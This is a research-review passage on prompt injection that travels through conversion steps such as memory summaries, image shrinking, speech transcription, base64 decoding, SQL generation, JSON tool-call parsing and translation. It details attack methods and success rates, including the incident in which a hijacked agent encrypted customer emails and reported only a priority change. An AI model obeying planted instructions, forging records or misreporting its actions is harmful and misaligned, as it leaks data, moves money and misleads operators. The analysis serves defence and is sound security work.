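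A poisoned note may also spread beyond the task in which the agent saved it. Cisco found that one version of Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, where the model treated them as the user's own words. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco researcher Idan Habler warns that a single poisoned item could reach other sessions, other users and the helper agents that Claude Code starts. The flaw Cisco reported has since been fixed.

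### Remedies for stored notes

Developers can store the source of each note with it. Dabirsiaghi recommends that every item in a summary include its text and source, and that later summaries preserve both. Ordinary software should fill in the source, because a model can get it wrong or copy a false one from the attacker.

Software can also compare a new summary with what the user typed. Dabirsiaghi's version marks a claim about the user as unattributed if it resembles the untrusted text more closely than it resembles the user's messages. It caught 77 per cent of the false attributions and wrongly marked 2 per cent of the legitimate content. A stricter version that required exact quotations marked at least 72 per cent of the legitimate content, because good summaries paraphrase. Nobody has yet tested the check against an attacker who knows about it, and Dabirsiaghi expects that text imitating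 the user's wording would probably get past it.

Asking the user before saving a note would have exposed some of the instructions that Microsoft found, provided the question included the source. "Remember that you prefer ProductivityHub?" looks harmless to someone who has just clicked a button on ProductivityHub. People who see many such questions will also tend to approve them without reading them. An assistant could ask fewer questions by checking only notes that conflict with existing memories, but it would then miss the first false note on a subject, because there would be no earlier memory for it to conflict with.

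Habler recommends expiry dates for memories, which would limit how long a poisoned note can do harm. The importing firm's payment run came three weeks after the email, so expiry dates would have protected it only if the notes expired sooner than that. Such short expiry dates would also delete most of what makes memory useful.

Microsoft advises users to look through their saved memories and delete anything suspicious. This is practical for a short list of preferences, but less so for pages of summaries that a coding agent writes during a task. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. The references might help, but the assistant would write its explanation while the same poisoned note was still in its memory.

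An agent can ask for permission again after each compaction and ignore any approval in the summary. The user would sometimes have to approve the same command twice. In the attack on pi, asking again would have given the user a chance to say that they had never approved the command.

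## Other converters: images, speech, encoded text, queries and tool calls

Besides translating and summarising, the software around an assistant shrinks pictures, transcribes speech, decodes strings, writes database queries and parses tool requests. Each of these conversions can cause a downstream tool to use something different from what somebody checked.

### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

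Many AI systems shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that look harmless at the full size the user sees but show readable instructions once a program shrinks them for the model.

To shrink a picture, a program replaces several pixels with one. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, keeps one pixel from each block. If the program cuts the width and height to a quarter, it keeps only one pixel in 16. An attacker who knows which pixels it will keep can use them to draw a second picture, and the other 15 in each block help to hide that picture at full size.

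Trail of Bits, a security company, explains the attack in most detail for a smoother method called bicubic interpolation. It calculates each new pixel from a four-by-four square of old ones:

new pixel = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₆p₁₆.

The weights w are unequal, so changing a heavily weighted pixel alters the result much more than changing one of its neighbours. The attacker takes a picture with large dark areas and uses a standard optimisation method to choose how to adjust the pixels there. When the program shrinks the picture, the dark areas turn red except for the letters, which stay black. The contrast between the letters and their background is much weaker at full size.

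The attacker has to know how the target shrinks pictures, and software libraries implement the same method slightly differently. The researchers therefore gave each system test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and identified its method from the distortions.

Their most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. They connected it to Zapier, a service that operates other apps, in a default configuration that approved every tool call automatically. The user uploaded a picture and saw no preview of the small version. Gemini read the hidden text and used Zapier to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker.

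Image-scaling attacks also worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI product Genspark. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture but gave the model the scaled-down one, so even a careful user would have checked the wrong picture. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, and the calendar theft depended on the automatic approvals.

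The resampling program converted the picture faithfully, and the text it revealed then hijacked Gemini. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or showing the user exactly what the model receives. It advises against just looking for a safer shrinking method, because the attack isn't limited to the three methods that Trail of Bits studied. Thinkst's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, names audio processing as another step that attackers might exploit.

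### Words that a speaker never said

A voice assistant may transcribe what it hears and pass the transcript to an agent as the user's message. Anyone who can change the transcript can then give the agent orders with the user's authority.

*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) distinguishes two ways that speech transcription can go wrong. A transcriber may faithfully convert a harmful spoken command into text, or carefully designed noise may make it output words that nobody said. The second case isn't quite a hijacked conversion, because the noise causes an error that the attacker chose, but the transcriber isn't following an instruction.

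*You Are the Trigger* (2026) tested the step from transcript to action. The researchers put a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, into two speech models. The trigger was one person's voice. In the bank-transfer test, they used two minutes of real speech by the actor Judi Dench. When a backdoored model processed the target's voice, it could add a malicious instruction to the transcript. The researchers then passed the transcripts to four agents they had not tampered with, in a simulated environment. The added instructions led all four to make harmful transfers.

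The speaker says nothing unusual in this attack, so checking the audio for commands would find nothing. The agents' success rates are based only on transcripts that already contained the instruction (at most 32 per training run), so they overstate how often the whole attack would work on the target's speech. The attacker also has to tamper with the speech model, which is much harder than sending an email.

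Some newer agents process audio directly, without a separate transcript to inspect. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested 11 of them by playing malicious speech over the user's voice, and several followed the added instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest attack success rate, but this may be partly because it was bad at following any speech. It carried out only 42 per cent of ordinary instructions correctly with no attack, and 10.1 per cent during one. The researchers found signs that models with better speech recognition were more sensitive to some attacks. If that holds up, improving speech recognition could make this problem worse.

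*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) goes further, using sounds meant to escape a listener's notice.

An attacker who can telephone the agent may not need an acoustic trick. In *Aegis* (2026), three people tried to talk voice agents with full database access into misbehaving, with ten turns of conversation per attempt. They got past identity checks more often than synthetic voices did, but had no consistent advantage in the other four kinds of attack. Three people are too few for a reliable estimate, and persuasion probably mattered more than transcription in these attacks.

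### What decoding adds

Nobody has established whether the Morse code in the Grok theft got a command past a filter. Experiments on AI security agents provide some data on encoded commands, but they don't settle the question.

CAI, short for Cybersecurity AI, is an open-source framework for agents that look for weaknesses in computer systems. An agent of this kind reads pages from servers that may be hostile, and it can run commands on its operator's machine. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, set up a hostile server and sent CAI agents to examine it. Their main example runs as follows:

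1. The agent makes a first request and finds what looks like an ordinary web server.
2. It downloads the page, which contains a note posing as a system message. The note reports a vulnerability and includes a command in base64, a standard encoding that turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols.
3. The agent takes the string as evidence of the vulnerability and decodes it with an ordinary command-line program.
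4. The result is a command that would give the attacker control of the operator's machine. The agent prepares to run it, and the researchers intervene.

The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds. The agent saw the decoded command before deciding to run it, so the encoding didn't mislead it about what it was running.

The overall figures also suggest that decoding did little to make the agents obey. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried 14 variants ten times each on agents without guardrails. Direct, unencoded commands worked in 20 of 20 attempts, and commands encoded in base64 or one of three other encodings worked in 39 of 40. Across all variants, 128 of 140 attempts succeeded.

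They argue that encoding helps an attack get past filters. This is plausible, but the 39 successes don't show it, because those agents had no filter. They also report that their encoded attacks initially got past an earlier set of guardrails, but not whether those guardrails would have stopped the same commands unencoded.

New guardrails then stopped all 140 attempts. One of the new rules looks for a phrase that appears in the researchers' own attack pages, so this result is weak evidence that the guardrails would stop attacks worded differently. Mayoral-Vilches, who helped develop CAI, and Rynning acknowledge that the defences are fragile.

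*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a clearer case of faithful decoding, involving the chatbot DeepSeek. DeepSeek received a prompt to decode a base64 string and reply with only the result, and it did so correctly. The decoded text was web-page code containing a script, and DeepSeek's chat page treated it as part of the page instead of displaying it as text. The browser then ran the script, which could read the user's login token.

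A filter that searched the prompt for scripts would have found only letters and digits. To harm someone else, an attacker would still have to get the prompt into that person's conversation. If the chat page always displayed replies as text, the script would not run, whether it came from base64, Morse code or a plain request.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian see the same pattern in many older web attacks. In their view, the model usually carries an attacker's influence to a component that trusts its input, rather than creating the weakness itself. They give documented examples for five kinds of attack, including attacks on databases and command-line tools, and construct three more kinds by analogy. They tested one of these three, in which an agent sends web requests chosen by the attacker, on a mock ticketing application. The results varied substantially across seven models, so in that test the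 choice of model mattered as well as the design of the application.

### From plain language to a database query

In 2023, making a chatbot attack its own database took no trick. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) built a job marketplace with a chatbot, using the popular toolkit LangChain. When a user asks for the best-paid jobs in London, the model writes an SQL query, LangChain runs it on the database, and the model turns the result into an answer. The chatbot's database account had permission to read and change everything.

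With LangChain's standard instructions, a chatbot changed another person's phone number when a user asked it to in plain English. The model had faithfully translated the request into SQL. Parameterised queries, the usual defence against SQL injection, would not have helped, because they protect a query that a programmer wrote in advance, whereas here the user's words are supposed to determine the query.

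The researchers then told the model never to modify data. It refused a crude request to ignore that rule and delete a table. But when the message also contained a fake record of the same request succeeding, the model complied all 30 times.

An attacker didn't need to use the chatbot either. The researchers put instructions in a job advertisement, and a different user later asked the chatbot to describe the available jobs. The version that could run several queries changed a third person's email address, then answered the question without mentioning the malicious advertisement. This also worked every time, whereas a simpler planted instruction, telling the chatbot to say there were no jobs, worked on this version only 60 per cent of the time.

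Those rates are for GPT-3.5 and are mainly of historical interest. Pedro and colleagues couldn't reproduce the email attack on GPT-4 even in 2023. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but left signs of the attack in their answers.

### Return-to-tool

Agents now have access to real company databases. Researchers at TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, have revisited the problem with newer models. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park uses the name "return-to-tool" for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent use its authorised tools against the people it serves. The name is a reference to return-oriented programming, an older attack that chains pieces of code already in a program.

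TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes three attacks of this kind. The researchers built or simulated all three settings, though Park calls them "production scenarios".

In the first, an agent reads customers' support tickets and replies in comments that customers can see. It reaches the database through a connector that is supposed to provide read-only access. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. It puts the database in read-only mode before each query, but then passes on the query as one string, in which the database accepts several commands. The first command can therefore end read-only mode, and the next can write to the database.

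A malicious ticket contained instructions for the agent to read a table of login tokens and copy them into a comment. The agent did so in two tool calls, and the attacker could collect the tokens by opening the ticket. Only ordinary English would have passed through a firewall in front of the support website.

Datadog Security Labs had already disclosed the connector's flaw in August 2025. Docker hosted the vulnerable copy until early 2026, when TrendAI reported it and Docker took it down. By then, people had downloaded it more than 100,000 times. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* says the disclosure came more than a year before the removal, but according to the dates in the second part of the series, the gap was about half a year.

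In the second scenario the agent had legitimate write access, so the attacker needed no flaw in the connector. A ticket made the agent encrypt every customer's email address with the database's own encryption functions. The agent's report to its operator mentioned only that it had updated the ticket's priority. The researchers needed seven versions of the ticket, written with ChatGPT's help, to make the attack reliable. They reproduced the attack on six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but give no success rates.

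The third scenario has two conversions. When a customer uploads a picture of a passport to a bank, character-recognition software turns it into text, and an agent then sorts the text into fields such as name and date of birth and saves them. The attacker uploaded a picture with hidden text claiming that the record was incomplete and needed details from other recent passports. The software transcribed this text accurately, but the text hijacked the agent, which looked up the details and saved them in the attacker's own record. The website then displayed that record to the attacker for confirmation.

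TrendAI tested 200 versions of the hidden text on 13 models, a total of 2,600 runs. It summarises the results by saying that most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some data in response to at least one version. That could be true even if only a handful of the runs succeeded, so the summary is poor evidence that the attack usually works.

### The last conversion before a tool runs

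The read-only connector failed because it and the database treated the same string differently. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz looked for this kind of mismatch in an agent's final step, when software turns the model's text into a tool call.

A model usually writes a tool call in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. A guard reads the call and decides whether to allow it. A separate program, the executor, then reads the same text and runs the tool. The JSON standard does not specify how to handle some cases, such as which value counts when a field appears twice. If the guard and the executor handle such a case differently, the executor runs a different call from the one the guard approved. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz call this tool-call smuggling.

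Their main example comes from a benchmark of customer-service tasks. A user asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation, and the model writes a correct call. An attacker who controls a program between the model and the guard rewrites the call so that the reservation field appears twice, once with a capital letter. The lower-case field names another customer's reservation, and the capitalised one names the user's own. The guard ignores capitalisation, keeps the last value, and approves the cancellation of the user's reservation. The executor is case-sensitive, so it reads the lower-case field and cancels the other customer's reservation, refunding $1,203. The log records only the approved cancellation.

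Disagreements like this are common. Of 55 pairs of parsers in real use, 43 interpreted at least one repeated or disguised field differently. The researchers also found that 558 of 4,693 distinct tool descriptions from public MCP servers could lead different programs to different arguments or verdicts. Approving each call by hand doesn't solve the problem, because the approval screen also shows one program's interpretation.

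The airline attack requires control of a program on the call's path, which most attackers lack. An attacker who can only write a web page or document must get the model to copy the trick into the call. Where the researchers could see the call itself, none of the ten models in the study had put a repeated or disguised field into it. The researchers also tried to get a forbidden file name past a filter this way, but that failed in all 100 calls that contained the name.

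The models were less of an obstacle when a tool took JSON as the text of a single argument. When asked to copy this text exactly, they kept the field with altered capitals in 82 of 84 calls. The researchers later ran those 82 copies through a guard and an executor, and the two programs disagreed on every one.

Attackers who run a tool server can also copy a well-known tool's description and add one field. In the researchers' test, a note in a shared document said the field should contain the name of the user's computer, and the models supplied the name in 29 of 30 trials. The guard had the original description, which didn't forbid extra fields, so it approved the calls. Its log never showed the added field.

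The proposed fix is to interpret each call once, remove every field that isn't in the approved description, and give the same result to both the guard and the executor. If the call has to cross a network, the guard also seals it cryptographically so that nobody can change it in transit. It isn't enough for the guard to check its own interpretation and then forward the original text, because the executor will interpret that text again.

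The repair stopped every attack the researchers built and all 7,412 inputs they generated to test it. Only 361 of those inputs worked against an undefended guard and executor in one of their main tests, so stopping all 7,412 is less impressive than it sounds. The repair also let through all 1,120 harmless calls. However, it depends on somebody marking which arguments contain JSON, and none of the tool descriptions in the survey did so.

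### Which converters a developer can fix

| Converter | Input | Who or what checks it | Output | What acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image shrinking | Full-size picture | The user looks at it | Small picture with readable text | The model and its tools |
| Transcription | Speech | The user knows what they said | Transcript | An agent that treats it as the user's request |
| Decoding | Encoded string | A filter may scan the string | Command or script | A command line or browser |
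| Plain language to SQL | Question or support ticket | A firewall may scan the text | Database query | The database |
| Tool-call parsing | JSON text | A guard approves its own interpretation | The executor's interpretation | The tool |

Shrinking a picture, decoding base64 and parsing JSON all follow fixed rules. A developer can run the conversion first, check the result, and pass exactly that result to the next program. Sometimes the developer can also remove the step, for example by refusing oversized pictures.

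Nobody can do this as exactly for transcription or for translation into SQL, mainly because nobody can specify the correct transcript for every possible sound or the correct query for every possible sentence. Without that specification, no test can show that the model will always produce the correct output. Repeatability is a smaller obstacle, because a model can be set to give nearly the same output every time.

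SQL queries are still easier to control than transcripts because they are written in a formal language. A database can block the chatbot's account from changing phone numbers, whatever query the model writes, and Pedro and colleagues include such restrictions among their defences. TrendAI also recommends fixed rules for blocking dangerous operations, and advises against letting a classifier that estimates risk decide whether an agent acts. An agent that takes spoken requests has to accept almost any sentence, so comparable rules have to apply to its tools.

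Even an exact fix to a converter ensures only that the next program uses the same version that someone checked. For example, a preview of the shrunken image helps only if the user looks at it.

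## Controlled experiments on conversion and injection

Researchers rarely report how often their attacks on released products fail, but a few teams have run attacks many times under fixed conditions and counted the results. The earliest of these experiments relevant to conversion tested translation.

### Translating a question or answering it

A translator that receives a question should translate it rather than answer it. *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Sun and Miceli-Barone, 2024) tests whether six families of models do this. The models range from a T5 model with 61 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

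The researchers used a translation model to translate 817 factual questions from English into German, French, Romanian and Russian, and removed the bad translations. The models received each question twice, once alone and once after a sentence telling them to answer the question instead of translating it.

BLEU, the usual score for machine translation, didn't work here because it measures how much wording an output shares with a reference translation. A good translation of a question about films banned in Australia scored 23, while an answer that reused the question's words scored 39. Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore counted how many outputs ended in a question mark.

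When the sentence was added, the share of outputs ending in a question mark, averaged over the models, fell from 90 to 63 per cent for German into English and from 73 to 49 per cent for English into German. Sun and Miceli-Barone conclude that models are more easily distracted by questions in English, the language they know best. The averages may exaggerate the difference between the two directions, because the T5 models translated only from English.

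Larger models sometimes did worse, but the experiment doesn't support a general rule that bigger models are easier to hijack. When GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT translated English into German or French, performance peaked at the middle sizes and then dropped sharply. Two later OpenAI models of the largest size reversed the drop, and Llama 2 improved a lot when the prompt included one example of a correct translation.

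Checking for a question mark is also a crude test. Llama 2 sometimes repeated the English question, which counted as a success, and some T5 models produced blank output, which counted as a failure even though they had not followed anyone's instructions.

*A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) followed this up by testing systems from a 2024 translation competition, including general-purpose models and commercial services. It used five attack formats, and GPT-4o mini classified each output as a translation, an answer or something else. The table gives the percentage of outputs classified as answers.

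| Input | General-purpose models | Language models tuned for translation | Commercial services | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Order to answer, then the question | 46 | 26 | 14 | 22 |
| Fake finished translation, then a new task | 39 | 31 | 32 | 30 |
| Fake finished translation, with a worked example | 36 | 27 | 28 | 23 |
| Fake finished translation in JSON | 13 | 10 | 6 | 13 |
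| Fake finished translation in JSON, with a worked example | 22 | 10 | 6 | 14 |

The first row contains no attack, so its 6 or 7 per cent is probably mostly the judge's mistakes. The commercial services, whose robustness Miceli-Barone and Sun stress, lost most of their advantage when the input contained a fake finished translation. The low figures for JSON are less reassuring than they look because, in the last row, general-purpose models produced a translation only 47 per cent of the time, and nearly a third of their outputs were neither a translation nor an answer.

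The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reports that Google later moved its translation service to Gemini models, in December 2025. Users then found that a question in Chinese, followed by an instruction in English, could produce an answer instead of a translation. Nobody has published a success rate for this, and Miceli-Barone and Sun did not name the commercial services they tested, so it is unclear whether Google Translate became more vulnerable.

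### A translator can also leave the question out

A translator that doesn't answer a question in the source text may still fail by leaving the question out. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) designed a test that distinguishes this omission from a correct translation. Their study is the closest to a repeat of the 2024 experiments on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

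In one example, the model has to list every university in a document, into which the researchers insert a question asking which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers the question writes "California". A model that treats it as part of the document adds Stanford to the list, and a model that ignores it lists only the other universities. In the translation tests, the model answers the inserted question, translates it or leaves it out.

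The benchmark has 1,168 examples, of which 278 are translation tasks from English into five European languages. The others are editing, extraction or counting tasks. Hermon and colleagues ran them on 48 configurations, counting different reasoning settings and added defences separately.

Averaged over these configurations, the models answered the inserted question in 23.7 per cent of translations and translated it without answering in 53.0 per cent. They answered it more often when editing (37.2 per cent) and least often in extraction tasks (10.7 per cent). Hermon and colleagues suggest that translating and editing are riskier because the model can't skip a suspicious sentence without damaging the result.

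Across all four tasks, models answered plain questions 12.0 per cent of the time, but 37.0 per cent when the question came with a false notice that the original task was complete. When translating, they answered questions at the end of the text more often than questions at the start, by 11.5 percentage points.

The 23.7 per cent average doesn't describe any product, because the 48 configurations include some fairly small open models. A model may also answer a harmless trivia question more readily than it would send money.

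Hermon and colleagues give each configuration two scores. Security is the share of outputs that don't contain the answer, and fidelity is the share that include the question. No configuration did well on both. Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.5 per cent for fidelity but only 47.8 per cent for security. With a defence called SecAlign, its security rose to 99.3 per cent but its fidelity fell to 71.0 per cent.

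This trade-off comes partly from the definition of fidelity, which can count outputs that answer the inserted question or are garbled. Llama 3.3 70B handled the inserted question as data in only 57.1 per cent of outputs. SecAlign, which trains the model to follow the legitimate instruction, raised this to 70.1 per cent, so on this stricter measure it made the model both safer and more accurate.

Some defences make a model drop questions that it should process. DefensiveTokens cut the share of outputs in which Llama 3.1 8B answered the question to 1.9 per cent, but the model then left the question out of 53.7 per cent of its outputs. More training can reduce such omissions. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign version of the same model to prefer processing a question over dropping it, and dropping it over answering it. On editing, which this training did not cover, correct handling rose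 from 43.2 to 80.6 per cent, and the model still answered less than 1 per cent of the questions.

Even a translator that scored perfectly on both measures would not protect the importing firm, because the attack in the supplier's email requires only a faithful translation.

Hermon and colleagues do discuss what to do when mistakes differ in cost. Let α be the probability that a passage is malicious, C_sec the cost of letting a malicious passage through, and C_fid the cost of dropping a genuine one. Dropping the passage is then cheaper on average when

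α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec).

If a lost request costs the firm €100 of staff time and a fraudulent payment costs €50,000, the threshold is about 0.2 per cent. Nearly any request to change a bank account would exceed that, so the translator would drop honest ones too. A clerk who only reads the translation would want a much higher threshold, and one translator can't apply both thresholds to the same text.

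### How AgentDojo keeps score

Many measurements of agents that use tools rely on the benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a bank and a travel agency. Each test pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to another account. The attacker's text appears where a stranger could plausibly put it, for example in an email or a file.

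The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of pairs at over 900. Researchers report three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
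- The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Ordinary code calculates these scores by inspecting the simulation afterwards, for instance to see whether money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an attack that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

The attack success rate means little without the benign utility (the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when it isn't under attack), because an agent that can't do anything will also fail at the attacker's task. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues think this was partly because weaker models failed to carry out the attacker's instructions correctly.

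Their success rates are out of date, but *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) still uses the benchmark to compare 13 models from six providers.

On fixed tests like these, recent models rarely obey plain injected orders. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 0.2 per cent of 935 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an agent with GPT-5.2. Hermon and colleagues adapted 252 scenarios from another benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 did not use the attacker's tool in any of them.

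Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports a less reassuring test by the security company Zscaler, in which four of 26 models made a fraudulent payment. Zscaler sells protection against such attacks, and the count doesn't show how often each model would pay. An attacker who can keep adjusting the wording may do better than any fixed test suggests.

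### Forging a trusted record

The same GPT-5.2 agent did far worse against a different attack, which Choi and colleagues call agent data injection. The attacker forges facts that the agent relies on, such as who sent an email, instead of giving it orders.

A mail service records the sender of each message, but the body can contain anything the sender types. When an agent fetches an email, the model receives the sender and body as one piece of text, often in JSON, where quotation marks and braces mark where each field begins and ends. The attacker writes a body that looks like the end of one email and the start of another, with a false sender.

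An ordinary program wouldn't mistake the forged part for a second, genuine email, because the tool puts a backslash before each quotation mark in the body, so a JSON parser treats it as a plain character. But a language model infers the structure from how the text looks, and it often makes this mistake.

Choi and colleagues express the difference from ordinary injection in a formula. Let I be the instructions, T the data that the agent's own tools vouch for, U the data that strangers can write, and A the attacker's text, which arrives inside U. In ordinary injection, the model behaves roughly as though A were part of I. In agent data injection, it behaves as though A were part of T:

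LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U).

The instructions don't change, so the agent continues with the user's task but gets its facts from the attacker.

One attack on web agents depends on a conversion step. A page-reading tool strips out a web page's code and gives the model a compact list of its contents, with an identifier for each element. The user asks for a summary of a product's reviews. One review contains a line that imitates a list entry for a "Read More" button, but uses the identifier of the real "Buy Now" button. When the model tries to read more reviews, the agent looks up the identifier and buys the product.

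On the original page, the review was only text that nobody could click. The tool copied it correctly into a list where text and buttons look much the same.

The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source agent Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome prompted the user before clicking but didn't identify the element it would click. The attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.

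Two more attacks worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a user asks the agent to apply a fix recommended by a project's maintainer, but a stranger has posted a comment containing a forged entry from a maintainer. The agent then proposes the stranger's command. Claude Code's approval message described the command as the maintainer's suggestion, which would falsely reassure a careful user.

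In the other, a stranger proposes a change to a project's code and includes a fake record of the agent inspecting it. The agent treats the record as its own earlier inspection of a harmless change and moves to merge the malicious one. Dabirsiaghi's forged speaker labels worked similarly on coding agents' summarisers.

The attacker has to know the format in which the agent receives its data. Anyone can look up the format for open-source tools. Choi and colleagues extracted formats stored on company servers by jailbreaking the models, which doesn't always work.

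### How often the forgeries worked

Choi and colleagues first tested six models without an agent, using 157 test cases with questions such as who wrote the first comment. An attack succeeded if the model returned the attacker's false value.

| Model | Success with JSON data (%) | Success with web page data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3 | 33.3 |
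| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3 | 93.3 |

The six web figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only about 15 attacks and is less precise than it looks.

Attacks could work even when the forged punctuation was wrong. On GPT-5.2, curly quotation marks worked 43.3 per cent of the time and dollar signs 38.8 per cent. Completeness mattered more than correct punctuation. A complete fake record in JSON worked at least 31.3 per cent of the time on each of the six models, while loose fake fields never worked more than 20.0 per cent of the time.

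They then added 108 attacks of this kind to AgentDojo and ran them on an agent with GPT-5.2. Without additional defences, 49.1 per cent succeeded. This figure counts false statements in the agent's final answer as well as harmful actions, so it is not the share of attacks that would have moved money. Ordinary injection succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, but the comparison is a little unfair because AgentDojo has been public since 2024. Developers have had time to train models against attacks like the ones in it, while the forgeries were new.

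The next table shows what happened when they added defences to the agent.

| Defence | How it works | Successful forgeries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 49.1 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier scans incoming text | 50.0 |
| AlignmentCheck | A model checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4 |
| IsolateGPT | One model plans and another carries out the steps | 40.7 |
| Randomisation | Field names get a random suffix | 28.7 |
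| CaMeL, no policies | A separate model without tools reads untrusted data | 25.0 |
| CaMeL, normal | Labels track where data came from | 23.1 |
| Progent | Rules restrict tool calls | 22.2 |
| CaMeL, strict | Labels also track indirect influence | 0.0 |

Prompt Guard detected none of the 108 attacks, which isn't surprising because they contain no suspicious orders. AlignmentCheck let 94 through and referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one of those referrals. The agent was doing what the user had asked, so AlignmentCheck had little to flag.

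Random suffixes stopped attacks that had to imitate a particular field. They were less effective when the agent processed a whole list. For example, when asked to add up a customer's transactions, the agent included a fake one even though it had the wrong suffix.

The result for CaMeL's normal mode is the most relevant to conversion attacks. CaMeL is designed to track the provenance of data, but Choi and colleagues traced some of this mode's failures to a bug in a conversion step. When a model extracted a value from a tool's result, the software didn't copy the "untrusted" label to the extracted value, so the value got past the policies.

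The strict mode stopped every forgery, but its agent completed only 36.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.3 per cent with randomisation and 86.5 per cent with no added defence.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. The Hacker News quotes Choi as saying that the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned." Nobody has publicly reported a real attack of this kind.

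### When one model reads for another

These results also give some evidence about chains of models, in which one model's output becomes the next one's input. In CaMeL without policies, a model with no tools extracts values from the untrusted data, and another model uses those values in its tool calls. In IsolateGPT, an executor fetches the data and returns results to a planner.

Many forgeries still worked when they had to pass through another model, though the success rate fell from 49.1 per cent with the basic agent to 40.7 per cent with IsolateGPT and 25.0 per cent with CaMeL. These designs differ from the basic agent in other ways, so the additional model may not explain the whole drop. Part of it could also come from agents that failed at the user's task before the forgery could take effect.

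It would be a mistake to assume that a longer chain keeps weakening an attack at the same rate. If s₁ is the share that survives the first step, s₂ the share of those that survives the second, and so on, the share that survives n steps is

s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ.

In Dabirsiaghi's chains of repeated summaries, every false approval that survived the first summary also survived the next four. CaMeL's figure, by contrast, is about half of the original, and if every step had that effect, only about 3 per cent of the attacks would survive five steps.

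A likely reason is that the first model does most of what the attack requires by turning a strange passage in a web page into a plain statement in the system's own format. Nothing in particular would then lead later models to drop that statement. This is only a guess, because the two experiments used different attacks and measured different things.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments holds the attack constant and changes only whether a helper function converts it first. The translation tests stop at the translator's output, with no downstream tool. AgentDojo has downstream tools, but its three scores don't distinguish text the agent read directly from text that reached it through a summary.

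Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning came closest to a controlled experiment on conversion and injection when they compared plain and encoded commands. Their agents had no filter and obeyed almost every command, so the experiment was unlikely to find a difference between the two kinds.

A better experiment could use the importing firm's email. An agent with access to a payment tool would receive the same request in four ways:

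| Language | With the label "outside email" | As the assistant's own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | The original email, labelled | The original email, pasted into the notes |
| English | The translation, with the label kept | The translation, with the label lost |

If the agent pays more often when the English text is in the notes than when it carries the label, the lost label is the cause. If it pays more often for labelled English than for labelled Portuguese, the change of language has its own effect. Repeating all four conditions with a filter in front of the agent would show whether the Portuguese version gets past a filter that stops the English one.

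The researchers should also record whether the request survives translation, because

P(payment) = P(request survives) × P(agent pays, given that it survives).

A low payment rate could otherwise mean either that the agent is cautious or that the translator drops sentences, as some models did in Hermon and colleagues' tests. Genuine supplier requests would also need to go through the same four conditions, to show how many of them each condition blocks.

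By the usual statistical standards, the experiment would need only about 200 attempts in each condition to distinguish a payment rate of 10 per cent from one of 20 per cent. It is useful only if a model decides whether to pay, because an ordinary program that pays every request it finds in the notes would pay all 200.

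## Defences that inspect, mark or rewrite the text

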